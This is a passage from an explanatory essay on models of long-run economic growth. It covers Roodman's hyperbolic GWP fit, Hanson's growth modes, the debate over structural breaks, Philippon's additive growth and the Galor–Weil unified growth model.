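|---|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP from one million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP from one million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's GWP series from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
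| World population | 0.56 | 2175 |
| World income per person | 1.70 | 2028 |
| French income per person | 0.95 | 2065 |

Errors in the ancient data have little effect on the date. Roodman lowered every GWP figure in line with its HYDE error range, which cut the earliest by more than 60% and left recent ones almost unchanged. This moved the median from 2047 to 2050, and raising the figures by the same logic moved it to 2043. But each test moves all the early figures in one direction, so neither covers the possibility that the shape of the early curve is wrong.

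Recent data affect the predicted date much more. Ending the preferred series in 2000 gives an explosion year of 2031, and adding the next 19 years of data moves it to 2047. With De Long's figures, the predicted year has already passed.

For population alone, Roodman's estimate of B is about half of Kremer's 1.03. The estimated explosion year, 2175, has a standard error of 48 years. He thinks falling birth rates explain the delay, since there is no sign of it in the earlier population record.

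The equation fits income per person less well. In the fits to world and French income per person, the median simulated history starting in 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE. The predicted dates of 2028 and 2065 add little support for an explosion this century, because the models behind them reproduce the past so badly.

In Roodman's preferred fit, the chance that GWP never explodes, starting from its 2019 level, is about 10⁻⁶⁹. This assumes that the equation is right and its parameters never change. Almost all of the uncertainty is about whether those assumptions hold, so the number is useless as a forecast.

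The same calculation from the beginning of the series gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off, when the fit starts in one million BCE and uses annual modern data. Only one of the 99 histories Roodman simulated from that date exploded. One possible explanation is that humans were very lucky, and only the lucky histories contain anyone to write about them. The other, which he regards as at least partly true, is that the model leaves out too much. It has no Malthusian mechanism to hold income steady, and it uses the same parameters before and after the development of language. Dropping the three figures before 10,000 BCE and using one figure per decade after 1950 reduces the chance of never taking off to less than one in a billion.

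### How well the curve fits

The preferred model describes the general shape of the record well. Most observed GWP figures lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories that begin in 10,000 BCE. The data also clearly reject the alternative that Roodman tests, a single constant average growth rate for the entire period. As *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out, this test doesn't compare the curve with a jump in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution.

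A stricter check tests each step separately, using the model to predict a distribution for each observation from the one before it. If the model is right, the actual figures should be spread evenly across the percentiles of those distributions, and a high percentile at one step should not make a high percentile at the next more likely.

The preferred fit passes the test for an even spread, though Roodman suspects it passes only because 35 observations are too few to reveal a problem. It fails the other test because the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 fall at successively higher percentiles of their predicted distributions, while from 1960 onwards each figure falls at a lower percentile than the last.

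These percentiles come from a model fitted to the whole series, including the observations being tested. Roodman therefore repeated the test out of sample, fitting the model only to the data before each observation. Using figures up to 1700, he simulated many paths to 1820 and found that actual GWP was at the 95th percentile. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model now included the earlier acceleration. The four observations since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

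For a century, growth was faster than the model predicted, and for the past several decades it has been slower. Such long runs of error in one direction are harder to excuse than errors at random dates. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and says the model can't fully accommodate a change as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

His estimates also imply very large random shocks to growth. At the 2019 level of GWP, they put the standard deviation of the random part of one year's growth at about 10 percentage points, yet annual growth in his own data stayed between about −1% and 7% from 1950 to 2019. Because the model allows such large swings, several decades of slow growth are only mild evidence against it. With more realistic shocks, the same decades would probably be stronger evidence against the predicted acceleration.

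### What growth rate the model assumes today

The formula for the time left gives a rough check on the date of 2047. From 2019 there were 28 years to go. With B at 0.55, growth in 2019 should therefore have been about

1 / (0.55 × 28) = 6.5% a year

This estimate is approximate because it leaves out random shocks and the small constant term δ. But Roodman's totals for 2018 and 2019 show actual growth of 2.9%, less than half the estimate.

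The gap arises because the equation calculates growth from the size of the economy alone. Given GWP in 2019, it predicts growth of 6.5%. It would give two economies of the same size the same forecast, even if growth had been speeding up for fifty years in one and slowing down in the other.

If growth starts from the observed 2.9% and B stays at 0.55, about 63 years remain, which puts the end date near 2082. Starting from the 2000–2019 average of 3.7% puts it near 2068. These dates aren't proper estimates, because the model wasn't refitted to get them, but they show that the 2047 date is so early in large part because it relies on growth that hasn't happened.

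Later data widen the gap. By 2025, GWP was about $86 trillion. If Roodman's parameters stay the same, that level moves the end date to about 2051, four years later than the estimate based on data from six years earlier. A complete refit would probably move it later still, because the recent slow growth would also change the parameters.

### What a prediction of infinity can mean

To explain why the equation must fail before its end date, Roodman looks for a factor that the model can safely omit at ordinary growth rates but not at extreme ones.

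The equation may predict infinite output because it leaves out delays. It treats invention and reinvestment as continuous, and every improvement as available everywhere at once. In practice, people need time to build a factory or learn a technique. These delays hardly matter when the economy grows by 1% a year, but they would matter a great deal at 1% an hour. They rule out infinite output, although Roodman thinks output could still become enormous.

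The model also keeps investment rates and similar parameters fixed. People who saw growth accelerating, or the environment deteriorating, would presumably change how much they consumed and invested. Roodman doesn't say whether this would speed growth up or slow it down.

The most fundamental objection is that production uses energy, and the usable flow from the sun and the earth's interior is limited. Standard growth models omit this limit because they treat labour and machines as stocks that produce output without using anything up. In Roodman's simulations, adding a fixed stock of natural resources doesn't by itself prevent an explosion, because improving technology compensates for the scarcity.

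He gets a different result when production depletes resources. In that simulation, resources start out plentiful and slowly renew themselves. Their growth helps the economy for a long time and brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years. But as output accelerates, it uses resources faster than they recover, and both output and resources collapse. He doesn't offer this as a forecast, partly because nobody in the simulation reacts to the approaching shortage. He argues that a model can produce the historical acceleration without output ever reaching infinity, so the prediction of infinite output isn't by itself a reason to reject every accelerating model.

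Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted similar curves to population and output, interpret the infinity as a sign of an approaching change of regime. They think the old pattern must give way to another at roughly the date when the curve reaches infinity. The equation doesn't show what the new pattern would be. Growth could level off at a high rate, return to a low one or turn negative.

Roodman also simulated an economy in which output feeds back into technology, capital, population and skills. In two runs, the starting stocks of everything except population differed by about 0.3%. One economy exploded around 1800, while the other declined permanently. Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a warning that the world economy may be unstable and able to diverge sharply in either direction. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion. Models of this kind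 produce steady growth only under special assumptions.

That conclusion is easier to defend than the date of 2047, but much less useful to a forecaster. The physical objection is similarly limited, because it rules out the last part of the curve without showing where the curve stops being accurate. With B at 0.55, growth of 30% requires an economy about 66 times its present size, and a physical limit could lie well below or far above that size.

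## Fitting separate growth eras and testing for breaks

Roodman's single curve underpredicts growth in the nineteenth century and overpredicts it in recent decades. The main alternative divides history into eras, each with its own constant growth rate, and treats the agricultural and industrial revolutions as changes from one rate to the next. This fits the Industrial Revolution better, but an analyst has to decide when each era began, and steady growth within an era doesn't indicate when the era will end.

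### Three growth modes

The best-known model of this kind comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Hanson started from De Long's preferred series, which includes the fourfold allowance for new goods, and replaced its oldest population figures with newer estimates. He revised the paper until December 2000, and most of the figures below come from the May 2000 version.

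Hanson's first model added together several terms, each standing for a part of the economy that grows at its own constant rate, so total growth speeds up whenever a faster part becomes the largest. The best fit used four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Three of these look like hunting, farming and industry. The 58-year term has no obvious counterpart in history, and it seemed to him only to make the change from farming to industry more gradual.

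He therefore replaced the sum with a formula that lets each transition be sudden or slow:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a measures how easily one substitutes for the other. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. When a is 1, output is the sum of the two modes. When a is very large, output equals whichever mode is larger, so the switch is abrupt. The growth rate of total output is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new one. That weight shifts slowly when a is small.

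| Mode | Doubling time (years) | Became larger than the previous mode | Output multiplied by | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2,000,000 BCE | 480 | 152 |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | 190 | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 CE | over 590 | 144 |

The fourth column compares output at the end of each mode, or in 2000 for industry, with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. Hanson had no economic mode before hunting, so he compared hunting with the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

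For the change from hunting to farming, Hanson estimated an a of 2.4. The two competed for the same land and labour, so one largely replaced the other. For the change from farming to industry, he estimated 0.094, which means the two complemented each other, as when better farming freed workers for factories. With these values, the weight on farming took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, less than three doublings at the farming rate. The weight on industry takes about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230, or 68 doublings at the industry rate.

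This explains the odd date of 2020 in the table. In the CES model the world is only halfway through the industrial transition, so growth is still far below the 11.6% a year that a doubling time of 6.3 years implies. Growth has since been slower than the model implies. Hanson's parameters give an average of about 5.4% a year from 2000 to 2019, while Roodman's totals give 3.7%, or about 4.4% with an allowance like De Long's for new goods. The parameters also imply growth approaching 6% in the 2020s, but the IMF's figures are close to 3%.

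The sharp farming transition is doubtful too. Hanson later proposed, in the post *Testing My Growth Model* on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the change to farming was about as smooth as the change to industry, with growth rising gradually between 100,000 and 5,000 years ago. He cited archaeological evidence against a sudden revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. The estimate of 2.4 depends on a handful of early population figures, so it could easily be wrong.

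Both versions fit the series more closely than a hyperbola. Hanson reports average errors of 1.8% for the sum, 1.7% for the CES model and 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But his models each have eight free parameters, compared with three for the hyperbola, so they would fit somewhat better even if growth had followed a noisy hyperbola.

Taken literally, a sum of exponentials also implies that every growth mode existed from the beginning. Roodman points out that the growth processes behind the Industrial Revolution would then have existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, too small to measure. The term that doubles every 15 years halves 440 times when traced back from 1903 to 4700 BCE, which leaves far less than a billionth of a dollar. The formula is easier to defend as a summary of what happened. To explain the timing of new modes, Hanson suggests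 that a mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or that a larger economy makes more attempts to find one.

### Forecasting a fourth mode

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones. To estimate its speed, he divides the present doubling time by each past speed-up. In the CES model the present doubling time is 6.3 years, or 329 weeks. The smallest and largest speed-ups in the table give

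329 / 144 = 2.3 weeks

329 / 246 = 1.3 weeks

To estimate the date, he has to decide what stays the same from one mode to the next. One option is the number of times a mode doubles while it dominates. Hunting doubled 8.9 times and farming 7.6 times. If industry does the same from 2020, the next mode arrives in

2020 + 7.6 × 6.3 = 2068

2020 + 8.9 × 6.3 = 2076

The largest brains doubled about sixteen times, which would put the date around 2120. Another option is to use the factor by which each mode multiplied output. Under that rule, the industrial mode should have ended in 1976 or 1996, depending on which human precedent is used, and both dates had already passed when Hanson published the rule.

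The four-term sum gives different answers from the same data. The next doubling time would be about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years, and the possible dates run from 1963 to 2162. A four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, which falls short of explosive growth. Output that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson prefers the CES model, but its total squared error is only 8.5% smaller, which is very little evidence for choosing between such different forecasts.

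Hanson's forecast also changed as he revised the work. His *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a mailing-list message, gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the abstract of December 2000, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

Suppose Hanson is right that each speed-up is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. After n draws, the next is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls outside the range of the earlier ones with probability 2 / (n + 1). With three speed-ups, that probability is one half, so the next doubling time has only an even chance of lying between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. One of the three speed-ups relies on brain size, which isn't economic output. Without it, the next speed-up has a one in three chance of lying between the remaining two.

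Hanson also refitted his models to data ending in 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in De Long's series. The CES model predicted a 22-fold rise because it put the industrial transition in 2060. The sum could therefore follow a transition already under way in 1900, but predicting a transition before it starts is harder. Someone in the farming era who expected farming to last 8.9 doublings, as hunting had, would have put the next mode at about 3230 CE, twelve centuries late. If they had also expected the same speed-up as from hunting to farming, they would have predicted a doubling time of 3.7 years, which is roughly right.

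Past transitions, however many there are, cannot show that another is possible. Hanson accepts that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits, in which case a fourth growth mode would not occur.

### One curve or several eras

In his 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel compares Kremer's hypothesis that growth has accelerated steadily since farming began with the hypothesis that it jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that it had been speeding up steadily before then.

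His main reason is the poor quality of the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He also examined archaeological series, including some that infer population from radiocarbon-dated remains, and judged that the best-grounded ones weakly conflict with steady acceleration. He adds that Kremer's model probably exaggerates how much premodern growth came from innovation.

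A small error in HYDE's population estimate for 1 CE could account for the apparent acceleration in growth. In HYDE's central estimates, population grew by 0.040% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.055% a year from then to 1700. The two rates would be equal if 290 million people were alive in 1 CE instead of 232 million. That is an error of 25%, and HYDE's margin of error is 75%. For Kremer's series, the error would have to be about 73%, which is still just within HYDE's margin.

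Roodman replies that the question is whether the exponent B exceeds zero, not whether it equals one. When Garfinkel regressed population growth on population up to 1700, his range for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That excludes Kremer's value of 1, but it includes both zero, which means constant growth, and values near Roodman's 0.55, which would still send output to infinity in finite time. Even at face value, the result counts against only the strongest form of the hypothesis, and Garfinkel puts little weight on it because the data are so poor.

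Roodman also objected that claims about which curve fits better mean little without a specified model of the random errors, because any curve fits if the errors can be large enough. He still finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and that all the episodes are in the past, but he lacks a simple set of equations that would generate them.

The researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, defended continuous acceleration. He agreed that the estimates for 1 to 1500 CE are too unreliable to show it, but argued that three constant growth rates fit the better data after 1500 badly, despite having more parameters. He also noticed that the archaeological series speed up at different dates in different places. An analyst who fits two eras to each series, choosing a new break date for each one, will get a good fit even if growth followed one smooth curve with large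 random shocks. Garfinkel answered that an industrial transition that spread unevenly between countries, with help from American crops such as potatoes, needn't look like a clean switch between constant rates.

The data before 1500 can't show whether growth followed a smooth curve or moved through separate eras. After 1500, growth rose over several centuries, which is compatible with either a curve or a slow transition like Hanson's. The case for a distinct industrial transition seems somewhat stronger, because output in 1820 was well above what Roodman's curve predicts, but any such transition lasted for generations.

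The two accounts differ most for a forecaster in how to interpret the past fifty years. Decades of slower growth are evidence that a single accelerating curve no longer applies, but if growth comes in eras, a long period without acceleration is normal and is little help in predicting the next transition. Holden Karnofsky argues in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) that replacing the curve with Hanson's modes would not change his expectations much, because both extrapolations lead to dramatic acceleration this century. He concedes that there is no very strong reason to think that growth modes follow a pattern. Without a pattern, an era model is as compatible with no further transition as with a doubling time of two weeks by 2070.

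### How to test for a structural break

A structural break is a date at which the average growth rate, or some other parameter, changes. The test for a break is simple if the analyst chose the date before looking at the data. They fit one average growth rate to the whole series, then fit separate averages before and after the date, and check whether using separate averages reduces the squared errors by more than chance would. When the test allows only one parameter to change, the usual test statistic exceeds 3.84 in just 5% of series that contain no break.

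That threshold no longer applies if the analyst picks the date after looking at the series. Even pure noise will contain some date where the averages before and after happen to differ a lot. If the analyst searches for the date that most favours a break and then tests it as if they had chosen it in advance, a third or more of long series without a break will appear to have one. The remedy is to calculate the statistic at every permitted date and compare the largest value with a threshold that allows for the search, which is a little under 9 for one changing parameter.

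The search must exclude dates close to either end of the series, commonly 15% of it on each side, because an average over two or three years is too imprecise. In a 130-year series, this rules out roughly the last twenty years. The standard test therefore can't detect a very recent break, the kind forecasters would most like to know about.

The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks at unknown dates. For a given number of breaks, their procedure finds the break dates that give the smallest total squared error. It then adds another break only if the fit improves by more than a search through noise would produce. Persistent shocks can still produce false breaks, since a long run of good years can look like a new era.

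### Breaks in national series

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) applied Bai and Perron's test to yearly changes in US total factor productivity (TFP) between 1890 and 2019 and found a single break, in 1933. The test statistic of 21.7 is well above both thresholds, so choosing the date in hindsight can't explain the result. In the 1990s, Dan Ben-David and David Papell tested long output series for a range of countries. Most had a break around a world war or the Great Depression, and growth was usually faster afterwards.

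England's records go back much further. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) fitted a segmented trend, a line whose slope can change at a few dates, to annual output from 1270 to 1913. They found that the trend growth of output per person was zero until the 1660s and then accelerated twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it. The second acceleration was modest by later standards, and British income per person grew by only about 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1870. Crafts and Mills found a much larger increase in the trend growth of industrial output. In *Localized or generalized growth*, Pereira (2010) ran break tests on individual British industries and found that growth accelerated in most of them, not only in cotton and iron.

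An economist who runs a simple break test on wages instead of output could mistake the effect of an epidemic for the start of a growth era. English wages rose after the Black Death, for example, although technology had not improved. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate how wages respond to population and remove that effect, leaving changes in productivity. They find no productivity growth between 1250 and 1600, growth of 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

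The estimates changed considerably between drafts. Every draft dated the start of growth to around 1600, but the date and size of the second acceleration varied. An early abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4% per decade for 1600 to 1810, twice the published rate. In the draft of March 2023, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated 3% per decade from 1600 to 1760 and 6% after 1770. The dates matter partly because, according to slides from November 2022, Bouscasse and colleagues imposed a break in 1760, when their data on capital begin, and let a statistical procedure choose the date of just one other.

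Three and a half centuries without productivity growth, followed by a clear start, look more like separate eras than a smooth curve. But smooth acceleration requires only very little productivity growth before 1600. If land receives a third of output, as Kremer assumes, productivity had to rise by only about 0.4% per decade to produce the world growth in Roodman's series between 1 and 1500 CE. That rate would be hard to distinguish from zero using medieval wages. England also may not have been typical of the world, or at the frontier, before 1600.

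### Additive growth

All of these tests look for changes around a trend, so their results depend on the shape of trend that the analyst assumes. Economists nearly always assume that TFP grows by a constant percentage. Philippon argues that it grows by a constant amount:

next year's TFP = this year's TFP + b

If US TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 each year since. That gain was 2.5% of TFP in 1947, but 1.25% forty years later, when TFP had doubled. On this view, US productivity growth has slowed only because a constant yearly gain is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

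Additive growth fits the equation from the accelerating models, with TFP in place of output and B equal to −1, so the percentage growth rate falls as productivity rises. In research-based growth theory, additive growth arises when a given number of researchers adds the same amount to technology each year, regardless of how much is already known. *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth* also argues that theorists should treat exponential growth as one of several regular patterns.

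Philippon compared the additive and exponential models by repeatedly forecasting US TFP from past data alone. For 1947 to 2019, the additive model's typical error, relative to average TFP, was 0.047 for ten-year forecasts and 0.069 for twenty-year forecasts, compared with 0.064 and 0.112 for the exponential model. He then simulated 5,000 economies whose TFP grew exponentially. The additive model forecast more accurately by a comparable margin in only 2% of them, or 4% of those in which growth happened to slow down.

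Philippon builds a rough TFP series for earlier centuries from British income per person and switches to US data in 1930. He divides the series into eras with breaks at 1650, 1830 and 1930. The growth rates in the table follow from his yearly increases.

| Era | Yearly increase in TFP (1930 level = 100) | Growth at start of era | Growth at end of era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
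| 1650–1830 | 0.105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 4.18 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

An economist who assumes exponential growth will see the jump after 1930 as temporary, because the growth rate soon starts to fall, and will need one or more further breaks to mark productivity slowdowns. With a linear trend, the jump in 1930 is permanent and there is no slowdown to explain. An economist can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If TFP really grew by a constant percentage, its yearly increases would keep getting larger, and someone who assumed a linear trend would find a series of upward breaks.

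The ninefold jump in 1930 is probably exaggerated, since it compares British increases before that date with American ones after it. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) estimates that in American data alone, the yearly increase rose about three and a half times between the early twentieth century and 1950. The two earlier breaks have weaker support than the one in the 1930s. Philippon chose them from the historical record without the formal test he used for the United States, and his British series doesn't account for changes in hours worked.

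Jones and colleagues give the additive model a more demanding test. They let the trend drift in both the additive and exponential models, forecast US TFP ten years ahead from each date, and update the probability of each model as the outcomes arrive. Until 1960 the evidence is inconclusive. From the late 1960s it increasingly favours additive growth, whose probability is close to 1 by 2022 even for someone who began with a strong belief in exponential growth. The additive model also does better in most of the 23 countries they examine. They conclude that strong exponential growth doesn't fit and that a line is a useful approximation, though they don't claim growth is exactly linear.

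Most of this evidence comes from one long slowdown shared by rich countries, and other theories can also explain one. Additive growth also does not explain the breaks. Neither model predicted the change in the 1930s, and Jones and colleagues show that both models' forecasts for the 1950s were far too low.

The choice between a linear and an exponential trend makes little difference over the next few decades. If TFP keeps rising by the same amount each year as it has since 1930, its growth rate falls from 0.9% in 2020 to 0.7% in 2050, and TFP ends up only about 3% lower than it would with constant 0.9% growth. Jones and colleagues estimate that when growth is 2% a year, measurement noise of 1% would hide the difference between the two trends for about ten years. By the same formula, the noise would hide it for more than twenty years at today's slower rate. The choice matters more for counting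 past transitions, and anyone who uses that count to estimate the chance of another transition should check whether the count changes with the assumed trend.

### How long a new growth rate takes to show

Suppose growth has averaged 2% a year and varies around that average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, independently from year to year. It then rises permanently to 3%. The standard error of an average, the typical size of its random error, is 2 / √n points after n years. For the rise of one point to equal two standard errors,

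n = (2 × 2 / 1)² = 16 years

Sixteen years is optimistic. The observed average has only a 50% chance of passing the threshold after 16 years, and reaching an 80% chance takes about 32. The example also assumes that the old average is known exactly. If it comes from fifty years of data, the wait rises from 16 years to about 24. An analyst who doesn't know when the change began needs roughly three standard errors instead of two, which takes about 36 years.

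Correlated shocks lengthen the wait further. If good years tend to follow good years, 16 years of data contain fewer than 16 independent observations. When the correlation between one year's shock and the next is ρ, the wait grows by a factor of about (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.3 lengthens a 16-year wait to about 30 years, and a correlation of 0.5 lengthens it to about 48.

Breaks are easier to detect in less variable data. Philippon reports that US TFP growth after 1947 had a standard deviation of 1.22 points and no correlation between successive years, so a one-point rise in average growth would reach two standard errors in about six years. But Jones and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the shifts in US productivity growth in the 1970s and 1990s were hard to recognize at the time because business cycles obscured them.

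A large change in growth would be noticeable without a break test. In the first full year of 30% growth, output would rise 28 percentage points faster than the old average, or fourteen standard deviations. Even 10% growth would be four standard deviations above the average. However, a single extraordinary year could still be a rebound from a disaster.

A transition can be detected quickly and still come with little warning. In Hanson's illustration of a transition to his fourth mode, the effect first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, for example from 3% to 3.2%. The year before, the effect is less than a tenth as large. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

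Growth in individual sectors could reveal such a change sooner. Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. If it doubled every two years and made up 1% of output, it would add only about 0.4 points to total growth, too little to distinguish from normal variation. Seven or eight years later it would make up 10% of output and add nearly 4 points. The sector's own growth of 41% a year would have been obvious throughout. Hanson found a possible precedent in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double.

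## The Galor–Weil model of the escape from stagnation

Hanson's growth modes describe when growth sped up, but their constant growth rates don't explain why. Unified growth theory tries to explain it with a single set of equations that produces stagnation, take-off and modern growth without an outside event separating them. Galor and Weil built the founding model in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997), and the *American Economic Review* published a revised version in 2000.

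Le Fur (2025), in *Inside the black box of population growth*, traces parts of the idea to the 1950s, when Robert Solow, Richard Nelson and Harvey Leibenstein showed how population growth could trap a poor economy until a large burst of investment freed it. In 1958 Patrick Buttrick suggested that slow changes in technology or culture could make the trap itself disappear. These economists lacked a theory of why parents in richer societies have fewer children, which is central to the later model.

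### Land, workers and output

Output in each generation is

Y = H^α × (A × X)^(1−α)

where A is technology and X is land, which never changes. H is the number of workers, L, multiplied by their average human capital, h. Dividing by L gives income per worker:

y = h^α × (A × X / L)^(1−α)

If α is 0.6 and the population doubles, income per worker falls by 24% because each worker has half as much land. Doubling technology exactly offsets this. So with skills unchanged, income per worker rises only when technology grows faster than population. Galor and Weil leave out machines and landowners because including them would have made the model too complicated to solve.

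### What parents choose

Each adult has one unit of time to divide between working and raising children. Each child takes τ units of time to raise, plus e units to educate. Each child has one parent in the model, so one child per adult keeps the population constant.

Parents care about their own consumption and about how much their children will earn in total, which depends on both the number of children and their skills. But parents must first consume a subsistence amount, c. If z is what an adult would earn by working all the time, and n is the number of children, the best choice is

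n × (τ + e) = 1 − c/z, when z is below c/(1−γ)

n × (τ + e) = γ, when z is above it

where γ is the weight parents put on children. Poor parents work until they reach subsistence and spend the rest of their time on children. When wages rise they reach subsistence sooner, so they have more children, as Malthus said. Above the income threshold, they spend a fixed share of their time on children however rich they become.

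*The Galor-Weil Model Revisited* (Lagerlöf, 2005) sets τ at 0.15 and γ at 0.225. An adult whose potential income is 1.18 times subsistence then has to work 85% of the time, which leaves enough time to raise one uneducated child. At 1.29 times subsistence, the adult works 77.5% of the time and can raise 1.5 such children, which is the maximum. If each child also gets 0.075 units of education, the remaining 22.5% of the adult's time is enough for only one child.

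### Why faster change makes education pay

Parents in the model choose how much education to give their children based on how fast technology is changing. The reasoning comes from the economist Theodore Schultz. School adds little when farming methods have been the same for generations, because children learn all they need by watching their parents. Rapid change makes much of what the parents know out of date, and educated children cope better with it.

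In the model, a child's human capital rises with education and falls with the growth rate of technology, g, but education reduces the loss. Below some critical rate of technological growth, ĝ, parents give their children no education. Above it, they give them more the faster technology grows. Income doesn't affect this decision. In most earlier theories, parents switched to having fewer, better-educated children because they had become richer, whereas in this model parents in a rich society with static technology would not educate their children.

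Technology depends in turn on people:

g next generation = g(e, L)

It grows faster when the workforce is larger or better educated, and it grows a little even when nobody has any education.

### Two thresholds and three regimes

The model starts in the Malthusian regime, with a small population, slow technological growth and no education. As in Kremer's model, each improvement in technology eventually increases the population, and the larger population makes the next improvements come slightly faster.

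Eventually the population is large enough to push technological growth past ĝ, the first threshold. Parents start to educate their children, which speeds up technological growth further, and the post-Malthusian regime begins. Income per worker rises, but most families are still below the income threshold, so they use part of the gain to have more children. Galor and Weil find this pattern in Western Europe between 1700 and 1820, when total output grew by 0.6% a year and population growth absorbed about two-thirds of that growth.

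The second threshold is the income at which subsistence stops limiting parents' choices. Above it, more income no longer leads to more children, while faster technological change keeps raising each child's education. Fertility falls and the modern regime begins. Fertility peaked in 1871 in England and Wales and in 1875 in Germany. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 years for those born in 1897–1906.

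### A slow build-up and a fast take-off

A model could produce the same sequence if a lucky invention pushed the economy out of the Malthusian trap. Galor (2025), in *Unified Growth Theory*, rejects that account because British productivity rose gradually during the Industrial Revolution. But a gradual escape is hard to model, because if the Malthusian state is stable, the economy should return to it after every small improvement.

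The economy escapes stagnation because population growth eliminates the stable state that kept it there. When the population is small, the only stable combination is no education and slow technological growth. As the population grows, a second stable combination becomes possible, with high education and fast growth. The economy stays in the first because technology is changing too slowly to give parents a reason to pay for schooling. Eventually the population is large enough that even uneducated workers push technological growth above ĝ, the rate above which parents do have a reason to pay. The no-education state then disappears, and the economy moves to the high-education one. Each generation's education speeds up technological growth, which gives the next generation a reason to buy more education.

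At that moment, population passes a critical size while growing at about the same speed as before. The fast change comes from feedback between education and technology. Someone watching income or schooling beforehand would have seen almost no change in either. They could in principle have seen technological growth slowly rising, but not how much further it had to rise before the fast change began.

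Population size is also just one possible trigger. Galor and Weil point out that if the return to education rose with the level of technology, instead of with its rate of change, the economy would take off even with a constant population. They preferred to tie the return to the rate of change partly because some inventions of the Industrial Revolution replaced skilled workers.

### Lagerlöf's simulation

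The original model specified only the general shape of its functions, for example that education raises human capital at a diminishing rate. Lagerlöf supplied exact formulas so that he could simulate it. His version came out in a journal in 2006. For human capital he used

h = (e + ρτ) / (e + ρτ + g)

where ρ is the share of basic childcare that also teaches the child something. For technology he used

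g next generation = (e + ρτ) × a(L)

where a(L) equals θL, a fixed multiple of the population, until it reaches a maximum, a*.

| Quantity | Value | How he chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a generation | 20 years | Earlier models |
| Labour's share of output, α | 0.6 | An earlier model of the take-off |
| Time cost of a child, τ | 0.15 | US spending on children, 14.5% of GDP in 1992 |
| Modern education per child | 0.075 | US spending on education as a share of GDP |
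| Modern growth of income per worker | 2.4% a year | An earlier model of the take-off |
| Modern number of children per adult | 1 | Assumed |
| ρ and a* | 0.879 and 11.42 | Calculated from the modern targets |
| Weight on children, γ | 0.225 | Makes the modern population constant |
| Starting population | 5% of the level at which education begins | Gives about 600 years of stagnation |

The labour share and the modern growth rate come from a model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, and the cost of children comes from an estimate by Haveman and Wolfe.

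We can use these formulas to calculate how much the education loop adds. Technological growth is proportional to population without education, and to the square of population once education has started and had time to adjust. Education begins when L is 7.28, with technology growing by 96% per generation, or 3.4% a year. The population then has to grow by only 57% to reach the maximum scale effect, and technological growth rises to 236% per generation, or about 6% a year.

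The simulated paths have the right general shape. Technological growth and population growth rise together, then diverge as fertility falls. Growth in income per worker stays slow long after technological growth has sped up, because the rising population dilutes the gains, but it eventually reaches 2.4% a year.

The timing is much less impressive. The simulation doesn't predict the date of the take-off, because Lagerlöf chose the starting population to make the wait long enough. The population also has to grow twentyfold before education starts. If that takes 600 years, it grows by an average of 0.5% a year, about eight times the rate that Galor and Weil cite for the world between 1 and 1750. Lagerlöf also calculated the threshold from modern American spending and growth, without using any evidence from before the Industrial Revolution.

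Oddly, the formula for human capital also implies that human capital per worker, h, falls from 0.73 at the start of the simulation to 0.08 in the modern regime, even though modern workers are more educated. This makes some sense if h measures how well people's knowledge fits the technology of their time, but historians couldn't look up such a quantity to check it.

### Population cycles

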